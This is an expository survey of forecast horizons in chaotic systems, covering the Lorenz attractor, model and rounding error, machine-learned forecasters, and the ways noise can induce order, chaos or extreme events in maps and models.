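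In each time unit, a small ball of starting states shrinks in volume by a factor of about 860,000 but stretches along one direction by a factor of about 2.5 on average. It soon becomes a long, thin filament that folds back and forth within the wings. In 1999 Warwick Tucker proved, with rigorous computer arithmetic, that the motion is chaotic at the standard parameter values.

### The average horizon

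The largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.906 per time unit, so the Lyapunov time is 1.1 units. Under the horizon formula, an error of 0.001 grows to 10, about a quarter of the range of x, after ln(10,000)/0.906, or about 10 time units. Each further correct digit in the starting state adds ln(10)/0.906, or about 2.5 units, to the horizon.

How long a forecast lasts depends on its starting state. Boffetta and colleagues measured how long an error took to reach a fixed tolerance from many starting states. The times roughly followed a bell curve with a mean of 10.8 time units and a standard deviation of about 1.8, so about two-thirds of the forecasts lasted between 9 and 12.6 units. They then raised ρ to 166.3, where long calm stretches alternate with bursts of rapid error growth. The Lyapunov exponent rose only from 0.90 to 1.18, but the standard deviation grew to 4.4 units, more than half the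 mean of 8.2, and some forecasts lasted far longer than the rest. A forecaster who knew only the two exponents would expect the second system to be a little less predictable, but would not know that its average is a much less reliable guide to any single forecast.

### Where errors grow and where they shrink

The local growth rate follows from the equations. Near the state x = y = z = 0, where the fluid is at rest, errors in the most unstable direction grow at a rate of 11.8 per time unit, thirteen times the average, and double in 0.06 units. Near the centre of either wing, they grow at a rate of only 0.09 and take more than seven units to double. Two neighbouring trajectories that come down on opposite sides of the rest state go to different wings, one to the left and the other to the right.

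In some places every small error shrinks, whatever its direction. Writing out the rate of change of the squared distance between two neighbouring trajectories gives the condition

(z − 38)²/40 + 3y²/320 < 1.

Trajectories meet this condition near the top of each loop, where z is large and y passes through zero. A forecast becomes more accurate while they are there.

Smith mapped how long a very small error takes to double across the attractor. The doubling times form clear bands, ranging from less than one time unit to about seven or more. In some states, the error doubles just before the trajectory enters the region where errors shrink. In neighbouring states, across a sharp boundary, the error falls just short of doubling by then and doubles only after the trajectory has left the region. Because the pattern is orderly, a forecaster with a good model can tell in advance which forecasts will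 last. *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction* reaches the same conclusion for the atmosphere, where some weather patterns are much more predictable than others.

Smith illustrated this for a single forecast with an ensemble of 512 trajectories that started near x = 0, all consistent with the same observations. They spread out, but by time 0.4 they had drawn together again, so a forecast for time 0.4 was more accurate than one for time 0.2. At about 0.7 a few crossed to the other wing of the attractor while most made another loop. Some time after 1.5, the ensemble became more spread out than states picked at random from the attractor. The forecast was then worse than the climatology by the usual measure of squared error, yet it still contained plenty of information about where the system was likely to be.

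The ensemble also shows that a single best guess can mislead. At time 2.7 the members lay on both wings, and their average was close to x = 0, where there was no chance of finding the system. That average nevertheless has the smallest expected squared error. Smith warns that tuning a chaotic model to minimize squared error will therefore make it less realistic, because the tuning penalizes large swings that come at slightly the wrong time and so produces a model that moves too little.

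### Smith's case against the Lyapunov exponent

Smith concludes that the exponent does not measure predictability in any practical sense, partly because it is an average rate. Forecasters want an average time, and the inverse of an average rate can be far from the average time. He gives the example of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of their inverses is infinite, and the inverse of that is zero, but the numbers themselves average one-half. He adds that a chaotic system can have a large exponent even if its errors take arbitrarily long, on average, to double. He prefers to measure doubling times directly, for errors of realistic size and for the present state of the system.

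*Diffusion, Deviation and Divergence* (Smith, 2018), a conference abstract, makes the stronger claim that "infinitesimal uncertainties never pose a limit to predictability". This is true by definition, since an infinitely small error stays infinitely small for any finite time, but it does not apply to errors that are merely very small. In the Lorenz system, the trajectory goes round the wings many times before such an error matters. The error grows quickly in some regions, grows slowly in others and shrinks in others, so its overall growth comes close to the average. As the initial error gets smaller, the horizon lengthens faster than its scatter grows. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore a good guide to the average gain from another digit once the data are already accurate, but a poor guide to a single forecast that starts from rough data.

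The results of Boffetta and colleagues support this division. At ρ = 28, where growth rates vary little along the trajectory, they find that the formula gives a good estimate of the mean horizon. At ρ = 166.3 it fails, as Smith would expect. Neither result bears on his other claim, that forecasters usually lose accuracy because their equations are wrong.

### Model error and shadowing

A small model error acts much like an initial error of the same size. Boffetta and colleagues tested this by comparing the Lorenz system at ρ = 45, where λ is about 1.2, with a copy in which ρ was 0.001 too large. Averaged over 10,000 runs, the difference between the two systems grew at the normal rate once it exceeded about 0.001.

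The sizes match only roughly. The equation for y multiplies ρ by x, which is typically around 10, so the error in ρ shifts y by about 0.01 per time unit. The equivalent initial error may therefore be several times 0.001, but even a tenfold difference would change the horizon by only two time units.

Aksoy (2024), in *A Monte Carlo approach to understanding the impacts of initial-condition uncertainty*, used the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), with various values of r to measure how much model error limits the benefit of better measurements. Aksoy reduced the initial error from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁵ and counted the steps until the forecast was wrong by 0.1. With the correct r, each reduction in the initial error lengthened the horizon. With a slightly wrong r, the horizon lengthened at first, but further reductions abruptly stopped helping, and they stopped sooner when the error in r was larger. This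 limit resembles the one that random kicks impose on the doubling map, but a forecaster can raise this one by correcting the model.

Aksoy also found that model error can make an ensemble overconfident. When all the members shared the same wrong constant, the larger its error, the smaller their spread relative to their typical forecast error. Small differences in r between members had no effect on the horizon, but differences above a certain threshold shortened it sharply.

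NOAA's *Study showing how small errors in observations and models can impact predictability*, a summary for general readers, presents the similarity between model error and initial error as a new discovery, although Boffetta and colleagues had described it some two decades earlier. Its advice that weather services should improve their models as well as their observations is sound. But Smith's claim depends on which of the two errors is larger in a real weather model, and a one-line map with one wrong constant cannot show that.

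Smith also considers a worse error than a wrong constant. A model may be unable to reproduce something the real system does, whatever constants it uses. Smith calls this model inadequacy and proposes to measure it by shadowing. A model trajectory shadows a series of observations for as long as it stays as close to them as the measurement errors allow. The forecaster searches for the starting state whose trajectory shadows the observations longest. If that time is much longer than the forecasts people want, the model is good enough to treat that starting state as the true one, and the initial error is well defined. If every trajectory leaves the observations too early, no starting state is correct, and nobody can separate the initial error from the model error.

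Model inadequacy also affects probability forecasts. If the model is perfect and the N ensemble members are random draws from all the states that fit the observations, the true value is another such draw. It therefore falls outside the range of the ensemble with probability 2/(N + 1), or about 4 percent for 50 members. An ensemble that misses much more often has a defective model or badly chosen starting states. Adding members can make the probabilities as accurate as desired if the model is perfect, but Smith argues that this is impossible with an imperfect model, even one that can shadow the observations for much longer than the forecast lasts.

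This seems right for natural systems, whose exact equations nobody knows. But the exponent still matters. The experiment at ρ = 45 shows that it also governs how a model error grows once the error has entered the forecast.

### Rounding error and very long computations

Even with the right equations and starting state, a computer introduces small numerical errors. If rounding to the usual 16 digits (double precision) were the only error, a computed Lorenz trajectory would stay close to the true one for about 40 time units. *Nonequilibrium Time Reversibility with Maps and Walks* describes this effect in a version of the baker's map with an exponent of 0.64. It compares a computation in double precision with one that uses about twice as many digits. The two results still look the same after 50 steps but have nothing in common after 75.

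When a computer solves the Lorenz equations, its time steps usually cause more error than rounding does. A computer cannot follow continuous time, so it advances the state in short steps, each slightly inaccurate. Boffetta and colleagues ran the equations with steps of 0.004 and 0.0004 and compared both runs with one that used steps of 0.00004. Both differences grew at a rate of about 0.9, just as initial errors do. With the standard method they used, making the step ten times shorter reduces the error 10,000-fold, which by the horizon formula should extend the forecast by about 10 time units.

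With enough digits, an accurate enough method and enough computing time, a computed trajectory can follow the true one for any chosen period. Shijun Liao, an applied mathematician at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has taken this furthest. In 2014 he and Pengfei Wang published a Lorenz trajectory that is reliable up to time 10,000. By the formula, errors grow over that period by a factor of about 10 to the power 3,900. Liao and Wang carried 4,180 digits, and the calculation took about nine days on 1,200 processors of a supercomputer. The result shows that chaos sets no fixed limit on computing a trajectory from a given starting state. It does not extend forecasts of a real fluid, because nobody can measure a temperature to thousands of digits.

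Most computed trajectories of chaotic systems are wrong after a few dozen time units, yet researchers rely on them for averages and climatologies. A mathematical result called shadowing justifies this for an ideal class of chaotic systems. In these systems, a computed trajectory with small errors always stays close to some exact trajectory that started from a slightly different state, so its statistics come out correctly. The Lorenz system does not quite belong to this class, as *Certified World Models* (2026) points out, so relying on its computed statistics is justified more by experience than by proof.

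Rounding can distort the statistics too. A computer can represent only finitely many states, so every computed trajectory must eventually repeat one and then cycle forever. *When more data become less informative* (2026) studies how these cycles affect estimates of the Lyapunov exponent. Boffetta and colleagues note that the cycles are usually far too long to matter, except in systems with very few variables run at low precision. *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* also identifies these systems as the problem case.

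### Numerical and random disturbances compared

Computing errors depend on the method and the state, so they are poorly suited to representing the disturbances that real systems undergo. In *Stochastic approach for assessing the predictability of chaotic time series*, Khovanov (2021) proposed adding random noise stronger than the computing errors. He first solved the Lorenz equations from one starting state with two equally accurate methods, using steps of 0.02, and the solutions diverged abruptly at about time 11. He then ran 1,000 trajectories from the same state with much shorter steps and weak random kicks to all three variables, and these stayed together until about time 14. In both cases, the horizon was the time when the disagreement in x exceeded a tenth of its largest value, and it came when the trajectories reached the boundary between the wings.

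The noisy horizon, which Khovanov regards as an upper bound on any meaningful forecast, is a bound only for kicks of the strength he chose. Kicks ten times weaker would lengthen it by about 2.5 time units on average. The horizon was longer in the noisy runs mostly because the other runs used a coarse time step. It also depends on the starting state, and this one was probably easier to forecast than most, since extending the noise calculation for the doubling map to continuous time gives an average horizon of roughly nine units for kicks of Khovanov's strength.

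The order was reversed in the other system that Khovanov tested, a model of an electronic oscillator with an exponent of about 0.027. The two numerical solutions agreed until about time 600, and the noisy trajectories until about 300. After that, the noisy trajectories repeatedly spread apart and drew together again, without scattering over the whole attractor. Until about time 3,000, or about 80 Lyapunov times, there were still moments when all 1,000 lay within the tolerance. These returns cannot be predicted from the exponent, which makes them an excellent example of Smith's point.

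### How far machine-learned forecasters reach

A machine-learned forecaster learns to predict the next state from a record of past states rather than from the equations, then feeds each prediction back in to make the next one. *Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) points out that the forecaster's one-step error then replaces the initial error in the horizon formula. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) adds up the errors from all the steps, much like the kicks in the noisy doubling map. For a tolerance of 0.1, the resulting horizon grows from almost zero to around ten Lyapunov times as the training error falls from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷.

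Learned models also reproduce the logarithmic law. In *Certified World Models*, small errors in the starting state of a learned Lorenz model grew much as they do in the real equations, and each tenfold reduction in those errors extended the forecast horizon by the time expected from the true Lyapunov exponent.

Models trained on the Lorenz system alone typically forecast it accurately for seven or eight Lyapunov times. A common type is the reservoir computer, a random network of simulated neurons in which training adjusts only the output connections. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) compares three models of this family, each trained on 4,000 points covering 100 time units. They reached 6.7, 8.1 and 8.2 Lyapunov times, and the tutorial for the software package *OpenReservoirComputing* (2026) also reports about 8. Khovanov's reservoir computer reached only about 4.5, although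 it was as large as one of those three, so tuning and the choice of starting state matter. A reach of 8 Lyapunov times corresponds to an effective initial error of about 1/3,000 of the tolerance.

Forecasts can last much longer when the data are free of noise. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (2025) describes a forecaster that fits polynomials to 32,768 noise-free Lorenz states, using arithmetic with far more digits than the data. In 90 percent of runs, the forecast lasted between 33 and 39 Lyapunov times, and the best run reached 42.6. The data had double precision, which is enough for about 37 Lyapunov times, so the forecaster had reached the limit set by its data. Once errors appeared in the best run, they grew by a factor of 2.7 per Lyapunov time, as they would have with the exact equations. The range from 33 to 39 extends less than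 a tenth either side of its midpoint, which is also good evidence that the exponent holds as an average over many loops.

Another approach is to recover the equations themselves. *Model discovery for dynamical systems with complex-valued product units* (2026) describes a network that found exactly the right equations for a variant of the Lorenz system in seven out of ten attempts with 3,000 data points, and in nine out of ten with 5,000. Having the right equations removes the model error, but errors in the starting state and in the arithmetic would still grow, so the paper's claim that this allows prediction "indefinitely" holds only without those errors.

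The models described so far must learn each system from its own long record. Since 2025 several groups have trained general models on thousands of chaotic systems, in the hope of forecasting a new one from a short record without further training. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, altered and combined 129 known systems, including Lorenz's, to create about 20,000 new ones, and trained their model only on simulations of these. On 9,300 unseen systems, it was more accurate than general-purpose forecasting models, some of them much larger. With the total amount of training data held constant, its errors fell as the number of different systems rose. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ChaosNexus*, used the same systems but also trained their model to match the distribution of states, and report better long-term statistics with similar short-term accuracy.

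Both groups state their horizons mainly in time steps, so they are hard to compare with the Lorenz results. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) gives a horizon in Lyapunov times, from tests on 135 chaotic systems with a record of about three Lyapunov times for each. A method that needs no training stayed accurate for slightly more than one Lyapunov time on average, under a fairly strict tolerance, and the fully trained models in the comparison did worse. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) finds that Panda follows a model food chain accurately for several cycles and then fails.

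Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, give a reason to doubt that the general models have learned much about dynamics. They forecast without equations, by copying what followed the closest match in the record. Given 512 points, or about 17 Lyapunov times, copying beat six pretrained models (not including Panda) on the same 135 systems. Chronos, one of the six, often copies in the same way, and it did better than plain copying only when the record was short.

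Forecasting by copying the best match in a past record improves slowly as the record grows. The distance to the best match falls in proportion to L^(−1/D), where L is the length of the record and D is the dimension of the attractor. For the Lorenz attractor, D is about 2.05, so extending the forecast by 2.5 time units takes a match ten times closer and a record more than 100 times as long.

Several of the pretrained models fail in the way Smith predicted for models tuned to minimize squared error. Zhang and Gilpin found that forecasts from TimesFM and Time-MoE, which were trained to minimize that error, stop oscillating and settle towards the average. Panda's forecasts eventually do the same. Forecasts from Chronos, which was trained to assign high probability to the value that actually follows, keep oscillating.

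None of these forecasters exceeds the limit that the horizon formula sets. Lai and colleagues say that earlier models predicted chaotic systems well beyond the "classical predictability timescale". If they mean the Lyapunov time, a forecast can outlast it and still be within the formula's limit. The polynomial forecaster's predictions lasted more than thirty Lyapunov times with noise-free data. The pretrained models have much shorter horizons because a brief record of an unfamiliar system leaves them with a large model error.

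## Noise that changes the chaos itself: a chemical map and rare events

Random kicks limit forecasts of the doubling map but leave its Lyapunov exponent at ln 2, because the map stretches small errors equally everywhere. Most chaotic systems stretch errors in some places and shrink them in others. Their exponents depend on how much time they spend in each place, which noise can change.

For a one-line map f, the exponent is the average of ln|f′(x)|, the logarithm of the factor by which a step multiplies a small error, over the states that the system visits. If p(x) is the long-run distribution of those states,

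λ = ∫ ln|f′(x)| p(x) dx.

*Analytical and Numerical Studies of Noise-induced Synchronization of Chaotic Systems* points out that adding random kicks to the map changes p but not f′. Where strong stretching and strong shrinking nearly cancel, a modest change in p can reverse the sign of λ.

### Noise-induced order in a chemical reaction

The Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction is a chemical reaction that oscillates, regularly under some conditions and chaotically under others. Researchers used experimental data to construct a one-line map of it, the BZ map. It has two branches, which meet in a peak at x = 0.3:

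f(x) = [a + ∛(x − 0.125)] e^(−x) + b for x ≤ 0.3

f(x) = c [10x e^(−10x/3)]¹⁹ + b for x > 0.3

The constants are a = 0.506, b = 0.0233 and c = 0.121 to three significant figures. The left branch is steep, with an infinite slope at x = 0.125. The right branch falls quickly and then becomes almost flat, so a step from near x = 0.8 shrinks a small error by a factor of more than 10,000.

With so much shrinking, the map can be chaotic only if the state also spends a lot of time where errors grow. A state that starts at the peak moves to 0.813, 0.023, 0.062 and 0.124, and then lands almost exactly on 0.393, a value the map leaves unchanged. Each step near this unstable fixed point multiplies an error by about 5.5. The state stays close to it for several steps before escaping, and without noise the error growth during these visits outweighs the shrinking elsewhere.

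In *Noise-Induced Order* (1983), Matsumoto and Tsuda simulated the map with a random kick after each step. As they made the kicks stronger, the exponent fell and became negative. They attribute this to noise keeping the state away from the unstable fixed point. The state approaches that point through 0.124, where the curve is so steep that a kick of 0.001 can send the state to 0.53 instead of 0.39. The state then spends more time near the peak, where the curve is flat and errors almost vanish. With kicks of up to 0.01, the motion had one dominant frequency. Its spectrum looked the same as that of a version of the map with a stable six-step cycle and equally strong noise.

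To test the explanation, they built two other families of maps in which they could adjust the steepness of the left branch. Noise produced order only when the branch was steep. In the logistic map, which has no such steep stretch, kicks of up to 0.01 raised the exponent slightly, from 0.624 to 0.647.

A chemist who sees regular oscillations may therefore be looking at a reaction that would be chaotic without noise. Matsumoto and Tsuda suggested testing for this by gradually varying the conditions. In their simulations, the dominant frequency shifted smoothly if the noise-free map was chaotic, while other frequencies could appear if it was periodic.

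For more than thirty years, the evidence for noise-induced order came from simulations and experiments. Galatolo, Monge and Nisoli (2017) then proved in *Existence of Noise Induced Order, a Computer Aided Proof* that it occurs in the BZ map. They divided the range of x into about 134 million cells and approximated p from the probabilities of moving between cells. Their program kept upper and lower bounds on every number, so rounding could not affect the conclusion, and they also bounded the error from using cells of finite width. The noise helped because it blurs details much finer than the kicks. Weak noise blurs less and requires finer cells, so the hardest part was proving that the exponent is positive for very small kicks.

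With kicks of up to about 0.00004 in either direction, the exponent lies between 0.083 and 0.090 per step. It becomes negative when the kicks reach about 0.0001. As they grow further, it drops to about −0.08, climbs back to −0.04 and then falls steeply. With kicks of up to 0.0043, it lies between −0.604 and −0.603. According to *Efficient computation of stationary measures and the Lyapunov Landscape* (2025), rigorous work on this mechanism is still scarce because the usual theorems assume that a map stretches errors much more evenly. *How Does Noise Induce Order?* (Nisoli, 2023) gives a general, easily checked condition that guarantees a transition from chaos to order.

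### Identical kicks and different kicks

The negative exponent of the noisy BZ map means that the difference between two copies of the system shrinks when both receive the same noise realization. A real forecaster does not know the future noise, so the negative exponent does not make the map predictable for ever.

Boffetta and colleagues therefore distinguish two growth rates. They write λσ for the rate at which two copies separate when they receive identical kicks, and Kσ for the rate when they receive different ones. To measure Kσ, start two copies a small distance δ₀ apart and wait until the distance reaches the tolerance Δ. Then move the copies back to a distance of δ₀ and repeat. If the average wait is τ,

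Kσ = (1/τ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

This is the horizon formula rearranged, so Kσ gives the average forecast horizon directly. It applies when the initial error is much larger than the kicks. In the BZ map, λσ changes from positive to negative as the noise gets stronger, but Boffetta and colleagues find that Kσ stays positive and barely changes. Noise therefore makes the reaction more orderly without making its state easier to forecast precisely.

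Matsumoto and Tsuda themselves had doubts about using the exponent when the noise is strong. They also calculated the entropy of a record that showed only whether the state was to the left or the right of the peak at each step. This entropy dropped abruptly as the noise increased, so noise made the left–right record more predictable, although it did little to improve forecasts of the exact value.

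### Why shrinking cannot cancel later growth

Boffetta and colleagues explain the gap between the two rates with a system that alternates between two rules. For a number of steps it doubles x, as the doubling map does, and for the same number of steps it divides x by 4. Small kicks follow every step. With identical kicks, the average growth rate is

λσ = ½ (ln 2 + ln ¼) = −0.35 per step,

so errors shrink overall. The table follows a small error through spells of 20 steps, with kicks of about 10⁻⁷. It gives rough sizes and leaves aside the jumps where the rule drops the whole-number part of x.

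| Stage | Identical kicks | Different kicks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| After 20 doublings | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After 20 divisions by 4 | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| After 20 more doublings | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| After 20 more divisions by 4 | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |

With identical kicks, the error shrinks for as long as the spell of division lasts, and the next spell of doubling cannot make up for it. With different kicks, each step adds a new difference of about 10⁻⁷, so the error stops shrinking at about that size, and the next 20 doublings bring it back to 0.1. When the spells are very long, Kσ is therefore the average of ln 2 during doubling and zero during division, which is ½ ln 2, or +0.35 per step. The rate with identical kicks has the same size here but the opposite sign, because division by 4 shrinks errors exactly twice as fast, in logarithms, as doubling magnifies them.

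If each spell of doubling lasts only ten steps, the error grows from 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁴ before it starts shrinking again. It never reaches a tolerance of 0.1, so the forecast never fails and Kσ is zero. When λσ is negative, then, forecasts may never fail or may fail quickly, depending on whether any stretch of growth lasts long enough to raise errors from the size of the kicks to the tolerance. The BZ map alternates irregularly between stretches where errors grow and stretches where they shrink, which is why its two rates differ so much.

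In the alternating system, the horizon also depends a lot on when the forecast starts. With spells of 1,000 steps, a forecast started at the beginning of a shrinking spell lasts about 1,020 steps, however poor the measurement. A forecast started with an error of 10⁻⁷ at the beginning of a doubling spell lasts about 20 steps. Better measurements wouldn't extend either forecast much, because the kicks already limit both.

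### The double well and the entropy of the noise

The particle that slides between two valleys while random kicks disturb it is a case without any chaos. Its equation is

dx/dt = −V′(x) + √(2σ) η(t), with V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2,

where V is the height of the ground, η is random noise that is independent from moment to moment, and σ sets its strength. The valleys lie at x = −1 and x = 1, and the hill between them is ¼ high.

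The gap between two particles with identical kicks grows at the rate −V″(x), which is positive on the hilltop and negative in the valleys. To average it, weight each position by the time the particle spends there, which is proportional to e^(−V/σ). Integration by parts then gives

λσ = −(1/σ) × (the average of V′(x)²).

A square cannot be negative, so λσ is negative at every noise strength. The same holds for any landscape that rises without limit on both sides.

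With different kicks, the horizon depends almost entirely on the tolerance. At σ = 0.05, the noise alone shifts a particle that starts in the right-hand valley by 0.05 within about 0.03 time units, so a forecast to that accuracy fails almost at once. A forecast that the particle will still be in that valley stays useful for hundreds of time units. The typical wait for a crossing is proportional to e^(¼/σ), which is about 150 at σ = 0.05 and 22,000 at σ = 0.025.

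If a weak, regular push also acts on the particle, noise can even make the crossings easier to forecast. The push alone can't drive the particle over the hill, but with a suitable amount of noise, the particle tends to cross when the push is toward the other side. This effect is called stochastic resonance. A forecaster who knows the rhythm of the push therefore knows roughly when to expect the next crossing. Boffetta and colleagues note that stochastic resonance in chaotic systems looks much the same whether λσ is positive or negative, so the exponent doesn't indicate how regular the crossings are.

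In some systems the noise chooses at random from a fixed list of rules at each step. For these, Boffetta and colleagues give a simple formula for K, the different-noise rate:

K ≈ h + λ if λ is positive, and K ≈ h if it is not.

Here h is the entropy of the random choices and λ is the growth rate with identical choices. The formula counts the information needed to reproduce a trajectory to within the tolerance. Specifying the sequence of choices takes h per step. If λ is positive, longer trajectories also require a more precise starting state, which takes another λ per step. If λ is negative, a rough starting state is enough for a trajectory of any length.

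A model sandpile is an extreme case. Grains fall on randomly chosen sites, and a site that holds too much passes its load to its neighbours, which can start an avalanche. If two slightly different piles receive the same grains in the same places, the difference between them fades, and mathematicians have proved that λ is negative. But if one grain lands on a neighbouring site instead, within a few avalanches the piles can become as different as two such piles ever get. On a grid of 10,000 sites, the entropy of the random choice of site is ln 10,000, or about 13 bits, per grain.

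The formula can overstate what a user needs to know. Boffetta and colleagues consider a logistic map whose constant changes at random, with x becoming 4x(1 − x) with probability q and ½x(1 − x) otherwise. While x is close to zero, its logarithm grows on average by

q ln 4 + (1 − q) ln ½ = (3q − 1) ln 2

per step, so x dies away if q is below one-third. Just above one-third, x stays close to zero for long periods and occasionally bursts into large, irregular swings. The choices have an entropy of about 0.93 bits per step at q = 0.35. During the quiet periods, however, nobody needs to know them, because "close to zero" is an adequate forecast. If the bursts last a twentieth as long as the quiet periods, an adequate description takes only about 0.05 bits per step. For such a system, Boffetta and colleagues regard the average time between bursts as the most important quantity.

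### Noise-induced chaos

Noise can also make an orderly system chaotic. The logistic map x → 3.83x(1 − x) settles into a stable cycle through 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957, and near this cycle errors shrink to about a third of their size every three steps. The map also has chaotic trajectories, but they are unstable, so a state that starts close to them wanders irregularly for a while and then joins the cycle. Weak noise has little effect on this behavior, but stronger noise repeatedly knocks the state off the cycle and back among the chaotic trajectories.

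Sato, Doan and colleagues found that this happens in two stages (*Dynamical characterization of stochastic bifurcations in a random logistic map*, 2018). When the kicks are smaller than about 0.00025, the state stays within three narrow, separate intervals around the points of the cycle and visits them in a fixed order. When the kicks reach about 0.00025, the intervals merge into one. Two copies with identical kicks still converge eventually, but bursts of chaotic motion sometimes drive them apart first. The exponent becomes positive only when the kicks reach 0.00146, nearly six times the strength at which the bursts begin.

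Bassols-Cornudella and Lamb (2023), in *Noise-induced chaos*, explain the change of sign by dividing the states into a region where errors mostly shrink and a region where they mostly grow. If the system stays in these regions for average times τc and τe, and errors change there at rates Λc (negative) and Λe (positive), the exponent is approximately

(τc Λc + τe Λe)/(τc + τe).

As the noise increases, both rates and τe stay almost constant, but τc falls rapidly. Noise therefore produces chaos in this map by shortening the orderly periods, while leaving the disorderly periods almost unchanged.

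For a forecaster, the threshold at 0.00025 matters more than the one at which the exponent changes sign. Below it, someone who knows which interval the state is in can predict the right interval at any future step. Above it, an unforeseen kick can start a burst and ruin the forecast, even while the exponent is still negative. Sato and colleagues recommend watching for this threshold in applications such as power supply, where even a rare burst would be unacceptable. The threshold is sharp only if the kicks have a maximum size. If they follow a bell curve, one large enough to start a burst will eventually come, and in this map a large enough kick would even send x towards minus infinity.

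When noise is added to the Lorenz equations, increasing its strength first makes the system chaotic and then orderly again, according to *One-shot prediction of noise-induced bifurcations with reservoir computing* (2026).

### The dispute over populations and epidemics

Animal populations and epidemics are noisy and fluctuate irregularly. In 1991 David Rand and Howard Wilson proposed that epidemics of childhood diseases such as measles are irregular for the same reason as the noisy logistic map. In their account, epidemics can be irregular even if the underlying equations have no chaotic attractor, because chance fluctuations keep returning the epidemic to unstable chaotic trajectories.

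Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (2003), in *Can noise induce chaos?*, objected to calling such behaviour chaos. They built population models in which the exponent is negative without noise and positive with it, and others in which the signs are reversed. In these models, you cannot tell from the sign of the noisy exponent whether the fluctuations come mainly from chaotic dynamics. Dennis and colleagues would reserve the word "chaos" for deterministic systems, but they accept Rand and Wilson's main point that unstable chaotic trajectories in the underlying equations can strongly influence a noisy population.

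In *Chaos in a Noisy World*, by contrast, Ellner and Turchin (1995) had considered a strict separation between chaotic and random dynamics unnecessary and misleading in ecology. They proposed calling a noisy system chaotic if it magnifies disturbances (a "noise amplifier") rather than dampening them (a "noise muffler").

The two sides disagree more about the definition than about how populations behave, and neither definition measures how far ahead a forecast can reach. The noisy BZ map would count as a muffler because its λσ is negative, but forecasts of its exact state still fail quickly. Kσ is the rate that matters to the forecaster, and it is also the rate researchers normally obtain when they compare similar moments in a record, because different kicks followed those moments. Boffetta and colleagues consider it practically impossible to extract λσ from experimental data. To observe it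 directly, an ecologist would need two copies of a population that had received exactly the same kicks.

Field evidence for chaos is thin. In *Living on the Edge of Chaos*, Turchin and Ellner (2000) wrote that ecology still had no widely accepted example of chaos in a wild population. They proposed the voles of northern Fennoscandia as a candidate, based on both the records and a model of the biology. *Quasicycles revisited* (2003) reports that tests on short, noisy records can indicate sensitive dependence in quasicycles, which are fluctuations that noise keeps going in a population that would otherwise settle down. The exponent in these tests is often close to zero. Such exponents are common in records of field and laboratory populations, so some apparent cases "at the edge of chaos" may be quasicycles.

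### Forecasting rare events in a noisy system

Many users don't need the whole trajectory and only want to know whether something unusual is about to happen. Noise can affect such forecasts differently from forecasts of the state. Velichko and Pham (2026), in *Noise-Induced Predictability Redistribution Across Forecast Horizons of Extreme Events in Chaotic Dynamics*, tested this with a chaotic system of three equations:

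dx/dt = z(6 − y)

dy/dt = z² − 0.072y

dz/dt = x − 0.29z

The variable y occasionally makes a large excursion that lasts about 12 time units. Velichko and Pham counted an excursion as an extreme event if it peaked above 13.05, which is three standard deviations above the average peak. A noise-free run of 50,000 time units contained 45 such events.

They trained a standard machine-learning classifier to predict, from the last 15 time units of y, whether an event would peak within a 15-unit window starting 0 to 30 units later. They used the first half of each run for training, the next quarter for tuning and the last quarter for testing. Their score is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and around 0 for guesses. Without noise, the score fell from 0.64 with no gap to 0.37 with a gap of 5 units and 0.17 with a gap of 15. Giving the classifier up to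 90 units of history did not help.

Velichko and Pham then added random kicks to y at seven strengths, with ten runs at each. They paired each noisy run with a noise-free run from the same starting state. For gaps of 0 to 5 units, the average score rose from 0.456 without noise to 0.546 at a noise strength of 0.007, and nine of the ten noisy runs scored better than their noise-free partners.

Noise also roughly doubled the average number of events per run, from 36.5 to 78.8, without changing their height or duration much, so the classifier had many more examples to learn from. When Velichko and Pham trained it on the same number of events at every noise strength, it scored 0.436 without noise and 0.464 with it, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the extra examples account for much of the gain, and do not claim that noise made the warning signs clearer.

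Even the remaining gain may not reflect better forecasts, because the test data still contained more events when there was noise, and this kind of score tends to rise when events are more common. Suppose a forecaster catches half of all events and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the windows without an event. The score would be about 0.42 if 1.1 percent of windows contained an event, as in the noise-free runs, and 0.51 if 2.4 percent did, as in the noisy runs. That difference is as large as the entire original gain, even though the forecaster is no better at telling the two kinds of window apart.

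The harm from strong noise is better established. At a noise strength of 0.03, with equal numbers of training events, the average score for gaps of 5 to 15 units fell from 0.226 to 0.174, with a drop in all ten runs. More frequent events should have raised the score, so the noise must have destroyed information about what would happen that far ahead. Gaps of 0 to 5 units showed no such loss. Overall, the results show a clear loss at longer range and a short-range gain that comes mostly from more frequent events, although Velichko and Pham call this a redistribution of predictability. They studied only one system and one type of classifier.

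### Forecasting regimes

Noise can bring a more genuine benefit when the forecast is of a regime, a broad pattern that lasts for some time before another replaces it. Velichko and Pham cite 2014 work by Frank Kwasniok, who found that random forcing in simple models of the atmosphere improved forecasts of the regime but worsened forecasts of the trajectory. They also cite a 2010 study by Revelli and colleagues in which external noise improved forecasts of another simple model, much as in stochastic resonance.

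Noise can improve forecasts of a regime by making the regime last longer. *Variability and Predictability of a reduced-order land atmosphere coupled model* (2023) describes a mechanism of this kind that Dorrington and Palmer proposed for blocking, in which a stationary area of high pressure obstructs the usual westerly winds. In very simple atmospheric models, noise can make blocking more persistent.

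A small change in the persistence of regimes can considerably change forecast skill. Suppose two regimes are equally common and each has a 10 percent chance per day of switching to the other. A forecast that next week's regime will be the same as today's is right about 60 percent of the time. If noise reduces the daily chance of a switch to 5 percent, the same forecast is right about 74 percent of the time. The climatology gives each regime 50 percent in both cases, so the improvement is real skill. In Velichko and Pham's experiment, by contrast, the noise changed the climatology by making the events more common. A forecaster therefore has to compare each forecast with the climatology at the same noise strength to judge whether noise has helped.

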